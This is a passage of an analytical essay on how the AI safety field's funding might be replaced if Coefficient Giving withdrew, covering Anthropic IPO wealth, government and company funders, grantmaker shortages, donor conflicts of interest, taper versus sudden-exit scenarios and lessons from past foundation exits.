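The dates in the table come from lockups, agreements that stop existing shareholders from disposing of their stock soon after a listing. Lockups last up to 180 days for most employees and up to 365 days for the founders, although the timing of the company's financial results could end either period early. If Coefficient stopped making grants in January 2027, very little of this stock could help replace them for the first four months.

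Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants after taking the tax deduction. These accounts have no minimum yearly payout, so the money may not reach charities soon. If the employees' $70 billion paid out 5% a year, charities would receive $3.5 billion, and 29% of that would have to go to AI safety to replace Coefficient's grants. At 1%, charities would receive $700 million, which would be too little to replace those grants even if all of it went to AI safety.

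The share that will go to AI safety is the largest unknown. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. AI safety would need less than 3% of that. But Pollard (2026) found that charities for global health and animals are preparing for the same money, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some observers expect nonprofits connected to effective altruism to gain the most, which would favor AI safety but also those other causes.

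The founders' priorities may differ from the staff's. Amodei's January essay tied the pledge to inequality and the danger of extreme concentrations of wealth. The US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children.

The Public Benefit Fund seems the least likely of the three to replace Coefficient. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers affected by AI as the main example of what the fund might do, and explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because it also has commercial value. The company won't use the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic's other large commitments include $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

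Employees are therefore the most promising source in the short term. They can start giving sooner than the founders, and there are thousands of them, so one donor's change of mind wouldn't matter much. But a group that needs $35 million a year, as Redwood Research does, would have to win over many donors at once or find an organization that could collect their money.

### Governments and AI companies

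The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the British government's 2023 AI taskforce, can employ technical researchers for years without asking donors for money. It could hire some of the people who lost Coefficient grants and pay universities for research it needed. But the 2023 guess of $20 million a year for the taskforce is 2% of what Coefficient now commits, so the institute's budget would have to be many times larger now to make much difference to the total.

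Public research agencies have the same problem of scale. The US National Science Foundation gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2024. Agencies are also poorly suited to rescuing a group with three months of money left, because they usually announce a subject, collect proposals and send them to reviewers, which can take most of a year. A new field can also suffer when reviewers judge it by the standards of their own disciplines, as they did with the last proposals from the Biological Computer Laboratory. Public money is not always safer than private money, since the US government cancelled its area studies grants in less than three weeks.

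AI companies could afford to replace Coefficient, but they spend their safety budgets mostly on their own employees and put far less into their shared fund for outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund in late 2023 with help from philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it has a little over $10 million in total, about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 alone. In June 2025, the institute that first managed the fund announced its own wind-down.

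A company might hire a researcher whose nonprofit had closed. The research could then continue, probably with more computing power. But the company would decide what the researcher studied and published, and the public would have one fewer independent source of information about the company's systems.

Some of the work that Coefficient supports suits neither governments nor companies:

- campaigns for rules that AI companies oppose
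- investigations of how well companies keep their safety promises
- criticism of a government's own AI policy or its military use of AI
- university groups and courses that bring new people into the field
- grants to individuals with unusual ideas and no employer

Governments might pay for some training, since they also need experts. Companies might sponsor courses as a way to recruit. Private donors are likely to remain the main source of funding for the rest.

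### Too few grantmakers

Money can arrive faster than people who know how to spend it. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present level of giving. The possible replacements for Coefficient have small teams:

| Funder | Staff on AI safety, August 2026 | Expected giving, 2026 | Per person |
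|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $1,000m | $14m |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $200m | $15m |
| Macroscopic | 8 | $100m | $13m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $64m | $8m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $250m | $125m |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | $20m | $10m |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure stands out because the foundation is new and still hiring. When Taylor described its plans, the board was looking for an executive director.

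The other five funders had 33 people between them. To give another $1 billion a year at Coefficient's rate per person, they would need 70 more people. If each new grantmaker could move $30 million a year, as one recruitment notice estimated, they would need about 33 more. They would have to double or triple their staff while many grantees were running out of money.

The shortage of grantmakers might be less severe after a withdrawal than during an ordinary expansion, because Coefficient's own grantmakers could move to other funders, as people in other fields have done. Lawrence Frank kept working on child development when he moved from one Rockefeller board to another, and Carl Robichaud moved from Carnegie to Longview to work on nuclear security. Jacob Trefethen, who ran science and health grants at Coefficient, now leads the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences program.

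If Moskovitz and Tuna withdrew but Coefficient did not, its staff might not need to move. Coefficient already runs funds that other donors can join, and it could ask Anthropic's employees to fund the same grants it used to recommend to Good Ventures. That would be the quickest way to replace the money. The field would still rely on Coefficient's judgment, but more donors could disagree with it.

New funders could also copy many of Coefficient's decisions. Its public database lists 226 AI grants for 2025, so a donor can see which groups it supported and ask them for their latest plans. Renewing an established group's grant takes much less work than finding a new group. Copying doesn't help people who have never had a grant, and such people seem to have suffered most after FTX collapsed.

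Coefficient's growth is the best evidence that a grantmaker can expand quickly. Its AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 and will more than double again in 2026. But before that growth it already had years of experience and most of a team, which a new foundation in 2027 would not have.

### AI wealth and the scrutiny of AI companies

Much of the replacement money would come from people who got rich building AI. Some grantees test AI companies' models or argue for laws that would cost the companies money, so a donor who still owns stock in one of those companies could lose money by funding them. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Zaremba, who leads the foundation's AI resilience program, co-founded the company. Anthropic's founders could give away almost all of their stock and still control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder decisions, according to Sataua.

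Donors can influence a group's work without interfering. A group that gets most of its money from Anthropic's staff might investigate OpenAI more thoroughly than Anthropic, or leave a harsh sentence out of a report, and nobody outside would notice. Some of Good Ventures' grantees became more careful about what they said without being asked.

Coefficient has a conflict of interest too, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the stock, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success. Replacing Coefficient with AI donors would therefore make an existing conflict larger.

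Many of these donors joined AI companies because they worried about the technology. Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and Zaremba writes that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate models. Once a charity has sold donated shares, its budget no longer depends on their price, and if hundreds of employees give through separate accounts, none of them has much power over a grantee. These points are more reassuring for ordinary technical research than for work that could seriously harm a donor's company, because supporting safeguards in general is easier than paying for an investigation of one's own employer.

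Funders can also adopt rules against influence, as the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial did in 1927. Evaluators of AI companies need similar rules for both funding and access. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for publication, cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest. But Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Even an evaluator with a fully independent donor would need the company's permission to see most of what it was evaluating.

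### A crash in AI shares

The founders' pledges, the employees' gifts, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's commitments could all lose value at the same time, because they all depend on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, a fall of 21%. Each $1 drop in the share price reduces the combined value of the three Anthropic sources by about $3 billion.

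Having many donors gives less protection if they all own the same kind of asset. Suppose each of four funders has a one-in-five chance of losing most of its money over the next few years. The chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if their fortunes are unrelated, and 20% if their fortunes always move together. The true figure for AI donors is somewhere in between. On November 23, for example, Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4% while the Nasdaq index rose by about 6%, though one day is little evidence of how the two would move in a crash.

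A crash would be most harmful if it also made Moskovitz and Tuna's own holdings collapse and led Coefficient to withdraw, because the field would lose its main funder just as the likely replacements became poorer. If Moskovitz and Tuna instead cut their giving for personal or political reasons, the AI donors would still be rich and could take over.

After a 70% drop from the November 23 price, the three Anthropic sources would still be worth about $79 billion, and $1 billion a year would be less than 1.3% of that. Donors who sell early and hold cash or ordinary investments would avoid most of the loss. A foundation can also protect its grantees by setting money aside when it promises a grant, as the Rockefeller Foundation did before the Depression.

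The more serious danger is that donors would delay giving. The founders can revoke their pledges, and even a donor who intends to give may not want to sell shares at a third of their former price. The money would then remain in shares during the years when grantees needed it. A crash could reduce the need for some safety work if it slowed AI development, but the technology can keep improving even while investors lose money on AI companies.

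### A sudden exit and a three-year taper

Suppose Coefficient announces in January 2027 that it will make no new AI safety grants but will pay everything it has promised. The other funders keep giving $852 million a year. They add $200 million in the first year, $400 million in the second and $600 million from the third year on, as they hire staff and as Anthropic's stock becomes available.

These assumed additions would eventually replace 60% of Coefficient's grants, so *r* would reach 0.6. That is a little below the two thirds that Longview's original plan implied for nuclear security, and well above the most that other funders probably replaced in the year after FTX collapsed.

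In the alternative, Coefficient tapers its new grants to $750 million, $500 million and $250 million before stopping. The percentages compare each year's new grants with the 2026 total of $1,852 million:

| New grants | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden exit | $1,052m (57%) | $1,252m (68%) | $1,452m (78%) | $1,452m (78%) |
| Three-year taper | $1,802m (97%) | $1,752m (95%) | $1,702m (92%) | $1,452m (78%) |

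After a sudden exit, existing grants would delay the worst of the damage. If half of the $1 billion from 2026 were still unspent, Coefficient's grantees would have $500 million to use in 2027. Redwood and Epoch AI, which have grants lasting two and three years, could look for new funders before making large cuts. A group whose grant ended in February would not have that time. Applicants with no grant would have to turn at once to funders such as Manifund or BlueDot Impact. BlueDot gives fast grants to new projects but depends partly on Coefficient.

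The lockups would make the first few months particularly difficult. Until about May, existing funders would have to supply nearly all of the extra money and review many more applications with their current staff. They would probably put established groups first. By the time employees could give freely, some researchers would have taken jobs at AI companies, which already pay far more than most nonprofits. Later grants could not easily bring those researchers back.

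The taper would avoid most of this. Coefficient's grantmakers would stay in their jobs for three more years and could introduce grantees to new donors. Total new grants would fall by only $50 million a year through 2029. The one large drop, of $250 million, would come in 2030, more than two years after the founders' lockup ended. MacArthur also gave its nuclear grantees nearly three years, and many still failed to replace its money, but that field had no comparable group of new donors about to arrive.

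A taper would cost Coefficient $1.5 billion in this example, and it could also make other donors slower to act. If they added only half as much each year because the field still had money in 2027, total new grants would fall to $1,152 million in 2030, or 62% of the 2026 level. The field would then end up smaller than after a sudden exit that prompted donors to give more. Which effect is stronger depends on whether new donors mainly lack urgency or mainly lack time, staff and shares they can sell. In early 2027 the practical obstacles will probably matter more, which favors the taper.

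For some groups, the two schedules would differ mostly in when their funding ended. An organization campaigning for strict liability laws, for example, could not expect much money from governments, AI companies or the Public Benefit Fund. It could apply to Tallinn's fund, but with $35 million a year from other sources, that fund could replace only a few large Coefficient grants. Otherwise the organization would have to find employees of AI companies willing to support laws that might reduce the value of their shares.

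## What can funders and grantees do before a withdrawal?

Before leaving, a funder can give long notice, make flexible final grants and bring in other donors. Grantees can build up cash and avoid relying on one source. Studies of foundation exits mostly support these steps, but the studies are small and depend on people's own accounts of how an exit went. But money in an endowment can't pay for research now, and a limit on one funder's share can leave good work unfunded.

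### How long an institute can last

Suppose an institute spends $4 million a year. One funder provides 70% of this, or $2.8 million, and other sources provide the remaining $1.2 million. The institute holds $2 million in cash, enough for six months of spending. If the main funder stops suddenly and nothing else changes, the institute spends $2.8 million a year more than it receives. It runs out of money after 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

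A reserve of *m* months lasts *m*/*s* months after the loss of a funder that paid a share *s* of the budget. If the main funder had paid 35% instead of 70%, the same reserve would last about 17 months. To survive for two years without its 70% funder, the institute would need a reserve of $5.6 million, almost three times its present one.

Now suppose the funder tapers its support over two years, paying three quarters of the old amount in the first year and one quarter in the second:

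| | Main funder pays | Shortfall | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $2.1m | $0.7m | $1.3m left at year's end |
| Year 2 | $0.7m | $2.1m | gone after 7.4 months |

The institute lasts 19.4 months, about 11 months longer than after a sudden stop, but it closes before the taper ends. The two payments add up to $2.8 million, the same as one more year of full funding. A full year's grant followed by a sudden stop would keep the institute open slightly longer, for 20.6 months, because it would receive all the money before it closed.

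So a taper has no advantage for an institute that changes nothing, but it helps one that is looking for other money, because the first year's shortfall is only $0.7 million. If the institute also cut its spending by 10% at the start, it would last the two years, but end them with no cash and an annual shortfall of $2.4 million.

### What studies of exits have found

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Kibbe, 2017) draws on interviews with 19 people about more than a dozen exits. Funders and grantees were happiest when the final grants were generous and flexible. One foundation listened to its grantees and then reduced its funding over five years. Another cut every department's budget by a quarter and put the savings into a fund for final grants. By contrast, staff at one foundation learned of an exit about three weeks before they were due to meet all the grantees at a conference.

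Confusion inside a foundation about how long its support would last could also harm grantees. In one case the board had agreed to fund an initiative for five years, while the staff believed the funding would last ten. Only two of the ten grantees could continue the work as they had planned.

Fundraising help worked badly when it came at the end of a funder's support. One foundation hired fundraising consultants for the organizations it was leaving, most of which it had created, apparently without a single success. Another funder did better by bringing in new donors itself. Recruiting new donors therefore seems more promising than teaching grantees to find them, but it has to start early. One funder told Kibbe that its central role had discouraged other donors from joining. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, notes that other funders like to hear about an exit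 early so they can anticipate what grantees will need.

Behrens and Gordillo (2019), in *Foundation Exits*, surveyed both sides and found that they remembered exits very differently:

| | Foundations agreeing | Nonprofits agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation helped nonprofits build their capacity | 64% | 6% |
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
| Nonprofits had depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |

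Foundations most often said they had given two to three years' notice, while nonprofits more often reported a year or less. One nonprofit had received grants for eight or nine years and then got less than three months' warning. It had to change its staffing and start emergency fundraising, and an employee said the fallout probably "cost us more than we actually received". Both groups found general operating support especially hard to replace.

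The survey covered only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits. The nonprofits weren't necessarily grantees of those foundations, so some of the disagreement may come from the two groups describing different exits. But the foundations took an average of four years between deciding to leave and awarding their last grant, so many probably had time to give longer notice.

Some exits give a funder no chance to follow a plan. For *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues interviewed 47 people with experience at 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation. They distinguish exits planned from the start, exits that develop as priorities change, and forced exits, which can follow a financial crash or a death. One program ended with "no process" after a trustee died. In such cases, a grantee's main protection is its reserves and other income, as it was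 when FTX failed.

*Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives*, by Yu, Jhawar and Berman, concludes from a national review that a foundation can leave without undermining what its program achieved. Two of the three worked for a foundation, as did Kibbe. The newest guidance, *When Shift Happens* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2025), also comes from people at grantmaking organizations. None of these studies appears to compare grantees that received a taper with similar ones that didn't, so it is hard to say how much a taper helps.

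### Endowments and caps

A funder can also leave behind an endowment. Replacing the example institute's $2.8 million a year would take a $56 million endowment earning 5%, equal to 20 years of grants paid at once. Ford's endowed professorships kept area specialists employed after Ford left. When the Kellogg Foundation left Brazil in 2011, it created a fund, Fondo Baobá, to continue giving there, and MacArthur set up a similar fund on leaving Mexico, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy. But only one of the 14 foundations that answered Behrens and Gordillo's question had created an endowment on leaving.

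Endowments make less sense to people who expect very powerful AI soon. In five years, the $56 million endowment would pay for $14 million of research, and the original sum would still be invested. A donor who thinks the safety of AI will be determined in those five years would rather spend far more of the endowment now. A fund that paid $2.8 million a year for ten years and then closed would cost only about $22 million at the same return. Reserves have the same drawback on a smaller scale, since the institute's $2 million could have paid for half a year of work.

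An organization can cap the share of its budget that comes from one funder. In 2013 GiveWell decided to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. Open Philanthropy was then a small project inside GiveWell, but it grew to about half of GiveWell's expenses. In 2015 GiveWell raised the cap to 50% for that project and kept it at 20% for its work on top charities (*Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project*, 2015).

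Open Philanthropy was less strict with its own grantees. Holden Karnofsky said it was nervous about providing more than half of a group's budget but sometimes provided 95%. He worried that such a group would be afraid to annoy its funder because it had nowhere else to go for money.

Capping the main funder's share of an existing grantee's budget can do much of the damage the cap is meant to prevent. If the example institute adopted a 50% cap, its main funder could give only $1.2 million, as much as all other donors combined. Unless those donors gave more, the budget would fall immediately from $4 million to $2.4 million. A gentler rule would apply the cap only to growth, with the main funder matching any new money the institute raised elsewhere.

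Diversifying funding would be slow in AI safety. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that some good groups have funding gaps because they are trying to diversify, and money from other funders is scarcer than Coefficient's.

### The Open Society pause of 2023

The Open Society Foundations, created by the investor George Soros, gave away $1.5 billion in 2021. In June 2023 their board adopted a new operating model, soon after Soros's son Alex became its chairman. The foundations' president, Mark Malloch-Brown, explained the change to grantees in a July letter, *Open Society's New Operating Model*. The foundations would limit new grants from October until the end of February 2024 and cut their staff by at least 40%. They would honor existing commitments but not renew some of them.

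The letter assured grantees that the foundations were financially strong and were not abandoning all of their current work, but it did not say which grants would end. Newsday's *George Soros' Open Society Foundations plan to limit their grantmaking until February* (2023) reported that some grantees thought the uncertainty itself was harmful, especially for small organizations.

The day after that report, the director of the Berlin office told his staff the new strategy meant ending large parts of the foundations' work within the European Union. Grantees there said in August that nobody at Open Society had told them directly, according to Beaty (2023), in *George Soros foundation's Europe staffers, grantees in disbelief*. Márta Pardavi of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, said they had "no idea why this decision came to be".

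Some of the groups at risk worked on AI. A June 2023 report by the European Artificial Intelligence & Society Fund had found that Open Society and two other foundations gave core support to many nonprofits working on European AI regulation. It warned that the field could be left vulnerable if any of the three changed its priorities.

A pause can hurt even a grantee that the funder intends to keep. If the example institute's grant had expired in October, the five-month pause would have used up about $1.2 million of its $2 million reserve. If the institute had held only two months of cash, it would have run out of money in under three months.

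The process also took longer than the letter suggested. ABC News' *Soros' Open Society Foundations say their restructuring is complete* reported in July 2024 that the foundations had largely stopped making new grants over the previous year. By then they had notified the grantees they were dropping and given them $300 million in final grants, about a fifth of what the foundations gave in 2021. The foundations also turned their work with Roma communities into a separate organization, according to ABC News' *Soros' Open Society Foundations say they remain focused on human rights*.

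This was the second reorganization in three years. During the first, the foundations recommended $200 million in final grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring*. The money for departing grantees was fairly generous both times, but in 2023 many groups had to plan for months without knowing whether they would lose their funding.

### One large funder or several?

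Jack Lewars, the donor adviser, would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice as big. If one left, the other could become the majority funder of the groups it had supported. Each could also fund projects that the other had narrowly rejected or was too slow to consider. In the example, if two funders each paid 35% and one left, the institute would have 17 months to replace the money instead of 8.6. Lewars wants new donors to build up mid-sized funders into Coefficient's peers, without Coefficient shrinking. Coefficient's staff also say they welcome funders with different priorities, so the dispute is mainly about where the new money should go.

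Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and Lewars expects new funders to hire them away from existing ones. Muehlhauser wrote that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Lewars replies that no large funder is likely to more than double its giving in a year, so Coefficient couldn't spend all the new money anyway. He also thinks new funders could recruit from outside the field, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

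Commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was so severe. One said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient's staff increasingly design new projects and search for people to lead them, which takes much longer than judging applications. New funders with less experienced staff could still take over some of the simpler work.

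When a field has several funders, they also have to coordinate. Two of them may each give a large grant to the same group without knowing about the other's, and preventing this takes time on both sides. Lewars accepts this as a drawback of having more funders.

The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, describe with a simple model. Several people who all want to do good each estimate the value of a project, with some random error, and each can go ahead alone. If the project is harmful, it needs only one person who overestimates it. When each funder has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* funders backs the project is

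1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their example, the project's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, which makes *p* about 16%. The last column below applies the same assumptions to a project that is equally far above zero:

| Independent funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 93% | almost 100% |

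A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* argued that the curse has to be weighed against the good projects that a single funder would miss. The balance depends on how common harmful proposals are. If half of all proposals were harmful, and did as much harm as the others did good, two funders would do exactly as well as one, and four would do worse. If only one in ten were harmful, four would do better than one. Most failed courses and research papers waste money without doing much harm, so several funders are probably better for this kind of work. A single careful funder makes more sense when one bad project could do lasting damage, for example by spreading dangerous information.

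Lewars answers that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, which isn't very reassuring because the model already shows a high risk with four. His better reply is that several funders can compare notes, while a single dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend sharing information, and suggest that people who can each act alone demand stronger evidence or defer to a group decision. Funders who read the same reports and hire from the same circles will often make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes a second opinion less valuable.

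If a cap limited each funder to half of a project's money, the project would need approval from two funders. In a field with only two funders, a harmful project would then succeed only 2.5% of the time, but a good project's chance of success would fall to 71%, from 84% under a single funder with no cap.
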